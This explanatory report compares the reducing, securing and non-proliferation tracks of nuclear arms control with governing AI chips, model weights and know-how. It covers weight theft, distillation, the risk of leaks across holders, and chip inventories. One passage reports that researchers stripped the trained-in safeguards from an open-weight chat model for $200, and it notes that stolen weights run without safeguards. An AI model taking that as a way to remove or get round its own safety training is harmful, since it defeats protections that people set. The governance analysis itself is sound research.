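# Reducing, Securing and Preventing: Arms-Control Tracks Applied to AI Chips and Model Weights

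## The three tracks of nuclear arms control, and what frontier AI is made of

Nuclear arms control is the body of treaties, inspections, export rules and aid programmes through which governments try to limit the danger from nuclear weapons. Most of it follows one of three tracks: reducing existing arsenals, securing warheads and the material inside them against theft, and preventing states without nuclear weapons from getting them. Officials have pursued these tracks side by side for decades, through separate agreements and agencies.

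In the 2020s, people who work on AI policy began to ask whether the same combination could control frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. The idea is attractive because frontier models need very large numbers of specialised chips, which are physical goods that few firms can make. But smugglers can move chips, and the finished model is a file. To judge whether the approach would transfer, one has to know what held the nuclear tracks together, which was largely the material they all dealt with.

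### Cutting arsenals

Almost all treaties to cut nuclear arsenals have been between the United States and Russia (before 1991, the Soviet Union). Their first limit, SALT I of 1972, only froze the number of long-range missile launchers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides destroyed almost 2,700 of them while inspectors from the other side watched. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's own counting rules. START II never took effect. New START, signed in 2010 and the last of the series, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year.

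These treaties dealt with launchers more than with bombs, because a silo or a submarine is large enough for a satellite to photograph, while a warhead fits in a truck. Under SALT I, neither side inspected the other, and each relied on its own intelligence, as Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, an article on controlling military uses of AI. Inspectors under the later treaties could check how many warheads a missile carried. But no treaty between the two powers has required either to dismantle retired warheads, so a good deal of weapons material could remain in storage even after agreed cuts.

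*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally, estimates that the world's warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. At the start of 2026 there were roughly 12,187, about 83 per cent fewer. It is harder to say how much of the fall to credit to treaties. Most of it came in the 1990s, when the Cold War had ended and Washington and Moscow had also withdrawn thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty. The total is still shrinking only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads that their militaries retired earlier. Usable stockpiles are growing. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts them at 9,745 warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year before, though part of the rise reflects a revised estimate for Russia. Kristensen and Korda think that new warheads may soon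 enter the stockpiles faster than retired ones are dismantled.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 and nothing has replaced it, so the two largest arsenals have no binding caps for the first time in more than half a century. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, as the Los Angeles Times recounted in *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Both governments said they still kept to the limits, according to Fox News in *No limits, no inspections* (2026), but neither could check the other on site. Putin offered to observe the limits for another year. President Trump did not take up the offer because he wants a treaty that includes China. His under secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate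 in 2026 and going forward". China has about 620 warheads, compared with about 4,400 in Russia's military stockpile and about 3,700 in that of the United States, and it has traditionally answered that those two must make deep cuts first.

On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). President Xi left out the usual demand that the others cut first, though it is unclear whether this is significant. Daryl Kimball's editorial for the Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), called the result "useful but woefully insufficient" and noted that Washington was still not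 negotiating with either China or Russia. The United States and Russia still carry out a range of Cold War risk-reduction measures, including advance notice of certain missile launches, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*.

### Securing the material

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its nuclear weapons and weapons material were spread across several new countries with collapsing budgets. The US Department of Energy estimated that Russia and its neighbours held 603 tonnes of weapons-usable material at 53 sites, enough for some 41,000 bombs. A thief or buyer would have needed a few dozen kilograms to make a bomb.

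In 1991 US senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, sponsored a law under which the United States paid to dismantle, move and guard the former Soviet Union's weapons. The Nunn-Lugar programme began with about $400 million a year. By 1996 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent the thousands of strategic warheads on their soil to Russia. Over its life the programme destroyed 537 intercontinental missiles, 459 silos, 128 bombers and 27 nuclear submarines, and paid for better security for 260 tons of fissile material and at 60 warhead stores.

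Much of the work was mundane, such as installing barriers and detectors at the doors, computerising inventories, and requiring that nobody handle the material alone. After the Russian financial crisis of 1998, the Department of Energy, which ran a parallel programme, bought winter clothes and heaters for the guards.

Project Sapphire shows the securing track at its most complete, because it removed all the material from the site and so ended the need to guard it there. A warehouse at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, near Ust-Kamenogorsk in Kazakhstan, held about 600 kilograms of uranium enriched to around 90 per cent, left over from a Soviet submarine project. It was enough for 24 bombs, and it was poorly recorded and guarded. Russian officials did not want it back, and some called it waste. In October 1994 President Clinton approved an airlift. A team of 31 worked twelve-hour days for four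 weeks, repacking the contents of 1,032 containers into 448, and three C-5 transport aircraft flew the uranium to Delaware. The US government announced the operation on 23 November, after the uranium had arrived, and Kazakhstan received compensation worth about $30 million.

All of this required the consent of the country that held the material. Russia's atomic ministry was wary of letting Americans near sites it had kept secret for fifty years, so the first joint projects took place at plants handling low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used directly in a bomb. Congress slowed the work further by requiring that the money be spent on American equipment. In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not extend the agreement as it stood, and a narrower one followed in 2013.

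### Preventing new holders

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states and promise not to help anyone else get the bomb. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, with help from states that have it, and all parties, especially the five, must pursue negotiations on "effective measures relating to cessation of the nuclear arms race". On paper, that last obligation ties cutting arsenals to preventing new ones. Scholars dispute whether the cuts that followed made other states more willing to forgo nuclear weapons.

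The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, and their work resembles an audit. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare the results with the plant's books, seal containers, install cameras in storerooms, and return to check whether anything has moved. They use a threshold called the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a bomb becomes possible. It is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

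An audit of declared material does not uncover a secret plant. Governments learned this after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found a large undeclared weapons programme in Iraq, a member of the treaty. Since 1997 the IAEA has offered states an Additional Protocol that gives its inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites.

Supplier controls came from another failure, India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Members keep common lists of reactors, enrichment equipment, materials and dual-use machinery, and as a rule they sell the most sensitive items only to countries that open their whole nuclear programme to IAEA inspection. The group is not based on a treaty. Each member applies the lists through its own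 export law, and a seller outside the group can supply what the members refuse to sell.

North Korea is the hard case for the treaty, because the accounting worked but enforcement failed. In 1992 IAEA inspectors took samples that did not fit the amount of plutonium the government had declared. North Korea left the treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and now has perhaps 60 assembled warheads, by the estimate of Kristensen and colleagues. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, which brings the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. There have been fewer entrants (newcomers that gain a controlled capability they did not have) than he feared, partly because of the treaty and partly because alliances, expense and lack of interest kept states out.

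### One material under all three

These histories all involve fissile material, meaning enriched uranium or plutonium, the one ingredient nobody can make a nuclear weapon without. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the useful isotope, uranium-235, and raising that share to the roughly 90 per cent of weapons-grade uranium typically requires spinning uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and extracting it takes a chemical plant that can handle intensely radioactive spent fuel. These are industrial facilities, and there are few of them. An appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter lists 23 significant enrichment sites in 14 countries. By the same appendix's count, the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 565 tonnes of separated plutonium around the start of 2025. By volume, the uranium would fit in one long shipping container.

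Because the tracks share this material, work on one creates work for the others. A dismantled warhead leaves its plutonium core behind, and the United States has about 20,000 such cores in storage at its Pantex plant in Texas, according to Kristensen and colleagues. Without guards, disarmament would have left these cores open to theft. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons into reactor fuel and sold it to American power companies, which served both reduction and security. Guarding material also helps prevent more states or groups from getting the bomb, since stealing it would let them skip the slowest and most visible part of building one.

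Kazakhstan followed all three tracks within a few years. Under the Lisbon Protocol of 1992, it became a party to START I and promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. It sent its Soviet warheads to Russia, Nunn-Lugar money paid for the destruction of its missile silos, and the American aircraft carried out the Ulba uranium.

This was possible because the material is scarce, physical and countable. When someone moves a kilogram of uranium, it is gone from where it was, so a seller no longer has what he sold, and theft leaves a shortfall that a careful inventory can reveal. Once a government has diluted a stock, the only way to replace it is to make more, at considerable cost and in a plant that others may notice.

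Fissile material is countable only where inspectors can go, however, so it would be unfair to hold AI to a standard that uranium does not meet. The estimate of Russia's highly enriched uranium in Kristensen and Korda's appendix has an error of 120 tonnes either way, enough for thousands of bombs. Estimates for North Korea run from 330 to 1,860 kilograms. By the IAEA's count, Iran had 408.6 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent in May 2025. Israel and the United States then attacked its nuclear sites, and by March 2026 the material was no longer under safeguards.

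### What frontier AI is made of

Frontier AI has four main ingredients: chips, the training run that uses them, the file of weights it produces, and the know-how of the people who do the training.

Compute is the computing capacity of advanced AI chips, which descend from graphics processors and do enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Each of these operations is a FLOP. The H100, which the American designer Nvidia released in 2022, can do about 10^15 FLOP per second at a precision common in training. Analysts often measure a stock of mixed chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same work. Making these chips is at least as concentrated as enriching uranium. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces most of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Buyers install the chips by the tens of thousands in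 data centres, the largest of which draw as much electricity as a city.

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The weights start out random. In training, the computer feeds the model a fragment of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later rounds of training give the model tasks, such as programming problems, and adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

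Training a frontier model takes an industrial plant. California's law on frontier models covers those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, a plausible rate in a large run, would need nearly 8,000 years to do that much computation. To finish in three months, a developer would need about 32,000 such chips working together.

Running a model is a much smaller job than training one. The operator loads the finished weights into the memory of some chips, enters a question and computes the answer; the weights do not change. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would be a one-terabyte file, which fits on a cheap portable drive. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the model, though in practice an operator would use two standard servers with eight chips each. Running one copy therefore takes 16 chips, compared with 32,000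 to train the model. Serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies at once as autonomous agents, again takes a large fleet. Still, anyone with the weights and a modest number of chips can use the model on a small scale without having paid for the training. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight.

Know-how covers the choice and cleaning of training data, the design of the model, the settings of the training run, and the many techniques for keeping tens of thousands of chips working together for months when some fail every day. Unlike chips or weights, it cannot be put in a warehouse or on a drive. Researchers publish part of it. The rest stays inside companies, in internal documents and employees' heads, and moves when those employees change jobs. Better know-how also reduces the compute needed for a given level of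 ability, so a FLOP limit that constrains developers today may constrain them less in two years.

Chips seem like the natural counterpart to fissile material because they are scarce, physical and countable. The analogy is imperfect because a warhead contains its plutonium, whereas a model contains none of the chips that trained it, and those chips can then train another model. The weights are closer to the finished weapon, except that they can be copied without removing the original.

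Nuclear technology has always had peaceful uses, which is why the treaty bargain covers them, but Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity. They conclude that a regime meant to "bottle up" AI is unlikely to succeed because the technology is too widespread and too many parties would have to agree. Their conclusion concerns military applications in general, most of which need nothing close to a frontier training run, so it does not settle the narrower case of frontier AI. They also name restrictions on computing hardware as one possible way to verify an agreement.

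The pairings below are a hypothesis, and each row stands or falls with the condition in its last column.

| Nuclear item | Candidate counterpart in AI | What has to be true for the pairing to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Advanced AI chips (compute) | Nobody reaches the frontier without many chips, and inspectors can find and count them |
| Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Chip factories and the makers of their machines | They stay few enough for governments to watch |
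| Warhead | Model weights, plus the chips to run them | Holders can stop others from copying the file |
| Weapon design and engineering | Know-how of training | Know-how is of little use without large amounts of compute |
| State that newly acquires the bomb | Entrant: a state, company or group that newly gains a frontier capability | Entry takes long enough, and is visible enough, for others to react |
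| IAEA accounting and inspection | Registers of chips, inspection of data centres and large training runs | States and companies let inspectors in, and inspectors can tell a forbidden run from an ordinary one |

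## What copying means for weights, chips and know-how

Treating model weights like warheads makes sense only if the holders can stop others from copying the weights, and guarding fissile material gave nuclear officials little practice at this. A good is copyable if someone can take it without reducing the owner's stock, and if one escaped copy can become many at almost no cost. Uranium meets neither condition, because a theft reduces the owner's stock and nobody can turn 25 stolen kilograms into 50. When someone copies a weights file, the owner still has the original, and a week later there may be copies in a dozen countries.

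*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes chips, in economists' terms, as rival and excludable. They are rival because a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another, and excludable because whoever holds a chip can refuse to run other people's work on it. Data and algorithms lose most of both properties once published, a difficulty known as the "copy problem". Trained models fall in between, and the paper rates their excludability as medium and their detectability as low. A company can keep weights on its own servers and sell only the model's answers, but outsiders cannot easily tell where a copy is running.

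Much of what works on fissile material fails on weights because weights can be copied. An inventory after a theft finds nothing missing. Recovering the stolen file does not undo the theft, since the thief may have made more copies, and deleting every known copy does not prove that none are left. The airlift of uranium from the Ulba plant in Kazakhstan ended the danger there because nobody could have kept a duplicate.

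### How a capability spreads

An exact copy of a weights file performs just as the original does, and whoever steals it need not understand how the developer trained the model. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), the thief avoids the cost of training and can run the model without the safeguards that surround the commercial version. Developers also train some safeguards into the weights, but these are easy to remove. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that researchers used $200 and one graphics processor to remove them from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta.

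A developer who publishes weights gives everyone this freedom at once. Users run open-weight models on their own hardware, where the developer has little insight into what they do, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) think governments can control who builds advanced models because the chips are finite, but "very little can be done" about a model's spread after its open release. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, also reports that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

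Distillation makes a partial copy of a model. The copier sends the model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. No file leaves the owner's servers, and the traffic may look to the owner like ordinary paid use. The copier gets only the abilities that show in those answers and needs its own chips for the training.

Even so, distillation can transfer a good deal of capability. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, describes how DeepMind used it on its own Go program, AlphaGo Zero. The starting model could look at a board and guess at good moves. DeepMind had two copies play 25,000 games against each other, with each copy searching through possible moves and replies before it chose, which made it much stronger but took much more computation. It then trained the model to predict the moves the search would have picked, without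 searching, and repeated the cycle. Each round gave the fast version some of the slow version's strength. A rival who can see only the answers from another company's model may be able to do something similar, because those answers also contain the results of heavy computation.

In rediscovery, an entrant reaches the capability through its own research. Nothing has escaped, so better security at the original developer cannot prevent it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, show with a simple model why it becomes easier every year. The performance p that a developer gets for an investment of i dollars is

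p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h converts dollars into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Chips get cheaper, which raises f_h, and training methods improve, which raises f_a. The same performance therefore costs less over time. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. By 2021 it cost $5.

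Know-how spreads partly by copying, as when an internal document leaks, and partly by rediscovery. Pilz and colleagues observe that the leading developers now publish much less than before. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Such secrecy seems to delay others for a limited time. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that if the leading groups neither published nor leaked their methods, others could still learn what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier.

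Chips differ from weights because a stolen design does not give the thief a chip. Each chip still has to be made in a factory, and a layout drawn for one manufacturer's process needs extensive rework before another can use it. For this reason, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes controlling AI chips much as governments control fissile material. By number of suppliers, chips are the easier of the two to control. The dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company.

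Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI has no input as easy to keep from others as plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers already move advanced chips, Chinese companies can in time learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number that a developer needs. Nuclear technology, by contrast, "depends on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". They are probably right that chipmaking will not stay concentrated forever. But most countries without the bomb were not held back by a lack of raw uranium, as one of the best-documented cases of nuclear smuggling shows.

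### Drawings, viruses, ciphers and hacking tools

*The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) compares how states have dealt with physical and information technologies. Several physical technologies, including nuclear fission and chemical weapons, came under binding treaties. For information technologies, such as computer networks, Dumbacher finds informal cooperation at best. One reason she gives is that the harms are intangible and the uses are mixed, so leaders feel less urgency, especially if control means giving up a national advantage. Her comparison therefore cannot show how much of the poor record is due to copying. Four cases in which a government did try to control a copyable good help answer that question.

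Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear engineer, stole centrifuge designs in Europe and sold them. In 1987 he offered Iran the designs and a starter kit of parts for $3 million, and Iran built its first enrichment machines from them, according to Treverton and Arms in *The father of Iran’s nuclear programme*. He later sold Libya a nearly complete set of blueprints for a nuclear warhead. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) traces the warhead design to a weapon that China tested in 1966, and reports that Pakistan obtained the design from China in the early 1980s. China and Khan could each pass on the drawings and still keep a set.

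In 2004 Swiss investigators seized encrypted computer files from the Tinners, a family of engineers who supplied Khan, and found designs for smaller and more advanced warheads. A senior IAEA official doubted that the family held the only copies. The Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* notes that investigators reportedly also found the electronic design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. The Swiss government secretly destroyed about 900,000 files, apparently hoping that the case against the family would collapse. But *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*, by Albright and Rietz, recounts that copies survived in overlooked archives, with foreign governments and at the IAEA, and that prosecutors used them to rebuild the case. A government that could not find all the copies in its own offices had little chance of finding those that smugglers had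 hidden.

Control worked much better on the machinery. The IAEA's 2008 report on Libya, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, lists 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate bought from Niger between 1978 and 1981. Libya also had money, centrifuge drawings and, from about 2002, weapon documents. It ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges, but the shipments that arrived contained no rotating parts, and by its own account it never enriched any uranium. The IAEA concluded that Libya lacked the capability to design or make weapon components. The scarcity that mattered was industrial, like the scarcity of chip factories. Iran, which had more engineers and more time, turned Khan's drawings into a programme.

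Inspectors could also establish, from interviews with the people involved, that the network had delivered about 2 tonnes of uranium gas to Libya, not the 20 tonnes the two sides had discussed. Nobody could produce such a figure for the drawings. The IAEA noted with concern that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, "enabling easier use and dissemination". This precedent is more reassuring for chip designs and training know-how than for weights, because a weights file doesn't need a workshop to be useful, as a drawing does. It is already the finished product and needs only chips that are on sale around the world.

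Viruses copy themselves, so a single vial of smallpox can seed any quantity. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, two years after a laboratory escape in Birmingham killed a medical photographer. Laboratories then destroyed their samples or handed them over, and by 1984 only two official stocks were left, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. No outbreak has followed. But in 2014, workers clearing a storeroom on a US government research campus near Washington found forgotten vials from the 1950s, so the official count had been wrong for decades.

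Guarding the vials also matters less than it once did. Scientists published the genetic sequence of smallpox in the 1990s, and in 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had assembled horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA made to order by a company. This suggested that smallpox could be rebuilt from its sequence, so control now depends partly on the firms that make DNA and check what customers order. Control has held for more than forty years, the best record of the four cases. But smallpox had few holders and no commercial value, and almost every government wanted it gone, none of which is true of frontier models.

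Until the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Philip Karn, a network engineer at Qualcomm, tested the rules in 1994. Officials decided that a textbook containing complete encryption programs could be exported without a licence but a diskette with the same programs could not, even though anyone abroad could type in the code from the book.

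The rules did affect companies, which have to obey the law. For years American firms sold foreign customers browsers with deliberately short encryption keys, and in 1995 a French student broke one in about eight days. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study for Congress, urged Washington to promote the use of encryption instead. Tech Monitor listed the controls' damage to American industry among its main findings. The government lifted most of the controls in 2000. Intelligence agencies may have gained some years of readable traffic, but mainly from people who were not trying to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* raises the same worry that rules on information about AI would mostly hold back those who obey the law.

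The US National Security Agency kept a collection of tools for breaking into computers. One, called EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In April 2017 an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers published it. A month later the WannaCry worm used it to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to turn patients away. NotPetya followed in June and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. In 2019 the security firm Symantec concluded that a Chinese group had been using a version of some of the agency's tools at least a year before the leak, perhaps after spotting them in an attack.

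Once the NSA's hacking tools were published, nobody could take them back. But Microsoft had released a patch a month before the leak, and computers with the patch installed were safe from EternalBlue, one of the tools. Secrecy gave the agency exclusive use of the tools for some years, and after the leak only the patch limited the damage.

### Five holders or ten

In all four cases it mattered how many people held a copy. Suppose each holder of a model's weights has the same independent chance p of losing them in any year. The chance that n holders go T years without a leak is then (1 − p)^(nT). If p is 5 per cent, the chance of three years without a leak is 0.95^15, or about 46 per cent, for five holders and 0.95^30, or about 21 per cent, for ten. The 5 per cent is an illustration, not an estimate, and the result depends on it.

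| Yearly chance of a leak, per holder | 1 holder | 5 holders | 10 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 86% | 74% |
| 5% | 86% | 46% | 21% |
| 10% | 73% | 21% | 4% |

*Chance of no leak in three years.*

For ten holders to have a 90 per cent chance of no leak over three years, each would have to keep its yearly risk to about 0.35 per cent. Holders are unlikely to be equally careful. If four of five holders have a yearly risk of 1 per cent and the fifth has a risk of 20 per cent, the chance of no leak in three years is about 45 per cent. Without the fifth holder it is 89 per cent. Money for security therefore does most good at the weakest site, which was also the reasoning behind the Nunn-Lugar programme.

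The assumption that leaks are independent is doubtful. If all five holders run the same software, one flaw could expose them all in the same week. The chance of no leak is then higher than the table gives, because leaks cluster in the same years. In the extreme case, where all leak together or none do, the chance of a leak is the same with five holders as with one. On the other hand, a group that has broken into one company will probably try the same method on the next.

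Suppose five stores each hold 1,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and each has the same 5 per cent yearly chance of losing 25 kilograms to a thief. The chance of at least one theft in three years is 54 per cent, the same as for a weights leak, but the expected loss is about 19 kilograms, or 0.4 per cent of the stock. A theft of 25 kilograms could still lead to a bomb. However, the loss is limited to the amount taken, and a second buyer has to wait for a second theft. If police recover the metal, they also undo the loss.

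Every holder of a model's weights has a complete copy, so a leak from any one of them can expose the whole model. The effect of later leaks depends on what the first thief does. If the thief posts the weights online, further leaks of the same model change nothing. An intelligence service would more likely keep its copy secret, in which case a leak from another holder could still give the model to someone new.

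### What a stolen copy is worth without many chips

A model with a trillion weights can run on 16 H100s. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* assumes a rental price of $5.60 an hour for each chip, so running the model would cost about $2,150 a day, which a criminal group that stole the weights could afford. The developer can run 2,000 copies on its 32,000 training chips, so a thief running one copy would get only a very small fraction of the work that the developer could get from the same model.

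Ord argues that this gap could grow. Models do better on many tasks when they spend more computation on each answer, for example by reasoning at length before replying. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in this computation is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in the first and largest phase of training. If progress came mainly from this extra computation, a thief would save only the cost of training, which falls about fourfold a year for a fixed level of ability, and would still have to pay to run the model. At the scale on which companies serve leading models, running the model would cost far more than training it.

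The argument depends on when developers use the extra computation. Ord wrote it when training runs much larger than GPT-4's seemed to bring only modest gains, but he also considers the possibility that developers will use the extra computation during training. The gains would then end up in the weights, as with AlphaGo Zero, and a thief would get them without having to do the computation.

Cost also restrains some kinds of misuse far more than others. A company that wants to replace office workers, or a government that wants thousands of agents working around the clock, needs a large fleet of chips even if it stole the model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* makes a similar point about AI research. Under most plausible versions of an agreement banning certain research, a cheat who wanted to automate that research would need both a capable model and unmonitored chips. Chip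 controls are then a second barrier behind the security of the weights.

Someone who wants one dangerous answer, such as the design of a pathogen or a way into a network, may need only a few runs and can wait for them. Ord notes that a user could use 100,000 times the normal computation on a handful of important tasks, although in early 2025 models could not yet make good use of that much. Once a model has produced a dangerous design, the design can spread without it. A single copy of the model on a few rented servers is also extremely hard to find. Chip controls are therefore weakest against the small-scale misuse that governments most fear from terrorists and criminals.

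### Falling behind and staying dangerous

A stolen model does not improve by itself, while frontier models keep improving. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets those who already spend the most reach a higher one. They imagine three developers with large, medium and small budgets, and a possibly dangerous capability X. The largest developer reaches X first, the second reaches it later, and eventually an individual can too, but by then the leader has advanced further. The followers have gained absolute capability, since they can now do X, but their capability relative to the leader may not have improved.

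How much an old copy of a model matters depends on its use. In trading, lawsuits or air battles, the side with the better model tends to win, so a copy of last year's model loses much of its value. This supports Horowitz and Kahn, who say that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon changes a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. But some harms become possible once a model crosses a threshold, and in those cases AI is more like nuclear weapons. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, a better model elsewhere does not remove the danger. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a much stronger protein model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one.

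The owner of an old copy may also get more out of it over time, through further training or better ways of using computation on each answer. Changes in its targets can make it less dangerous. EternalBlue is harmless to a computer with the patch installed, and a stolen model that is good at finding software flaws becomes less useful as stronger models find and fix the same flaws first. Smallpox has become more dangerous even though the virus has not changed, because routine vaccination ended decades ago and most people alive today have no immunity to it.

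## Reducing the stock of chips and models

When the United States or the Soviet Union destroyed a missile, the world had one fewer. Reducing AI in the same sense requires something that inspectors can count and that becomes scarcer when someone destroys part of it. The candidates are chips, trained models, and the number of copies of a model that can run at once.

### What counts as a stockpile

Of the two, chips are more like an arsenal, because an inspector can read a chip's serial number, watch a machine crush it and cross it off a register. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes such a procedure in a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival.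 Under the draft, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and nobody may resell its parts without permission.

A limit would have to be set in H100-equivalents, since owners could otherwise comply by replacing old chips with fewer, faster ones. The superpowers did much the same when they put several warheads on each missile after SALT I froze the number of launchers. Inspectors who watch chips being crushed also can't tell how many the owner has hidden. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and that wide range suggests how uncertain a first inventory would be.

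Trained models are easier to list than to reduce. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. But eliminating a model means deleting every copy, and nobody can prove that no copy remains, as the Swiss government learned from the Tinner family's files. Open-weight models also have no list of holders. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using weights that are already public, and would restrict only how much further training anyone may give them.

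The number of copies that can run at once matters because a model's effect on the world depends on how much work it does. That number depends mostly on chips. If a trillion-weight model needs 16 H100s, then 20 million H100-equivalents doing nothing else could run about 1.25 million copies, each able to serve several users at a time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) comes close to measuring this capacity by estimating how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and running models. But governments could not destroy this capacity without destroying chips, and it grows whenever developers get the same work out of a smaller model.

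Inspectors can therefore confirm reductions only in chips. Other measures limit AI without reducing the number of chips or models, and are easily confused with reductions.

| Measure | Effect on a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction | Owners destroy chips, and next year there are, say, 18 million | Destruction of missiles under the 1987 treaty |
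| Cap | The stock may grow or shrink, but only up to a ceiling, say 40 million | New START's limit on deployed warheads |
| Freeze | The stock stays at 20 million, and new chips only replace old ones | SALT I |
| Moratorium | All 20 million chips stay, but owners suspend one use of them, such as very large training runs | The American halt to nuclear test explosions since 1992 |
| Consolidation | All 20 million chips stay, in fewer places | The move of Soviet warheads from Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Belarus to Russia |

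### How many chips there are

The most detailed public estimates of the chip stock come from Epoch AI, a research institute that draws on company accounts and analysts' reports. In January 2026 it put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* implies a total of about 20 million, because it lists Google as owning about 5 million, or roughly a quarter of the world's compute. Cuofano's newsletter *The State of AI Compute* (2026) gives 21.3 million for the end of 2025. Twenty million is a reasonable round figure for that date, give or take several million.

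The stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 4.1, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch's data. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. If it kept to that pace, it passed 40 million in the summer of 2026. Negotiators would have trouble agreeing on a baseline, because the stock doubles every seven months and START I took nine years of on-and-off talks.

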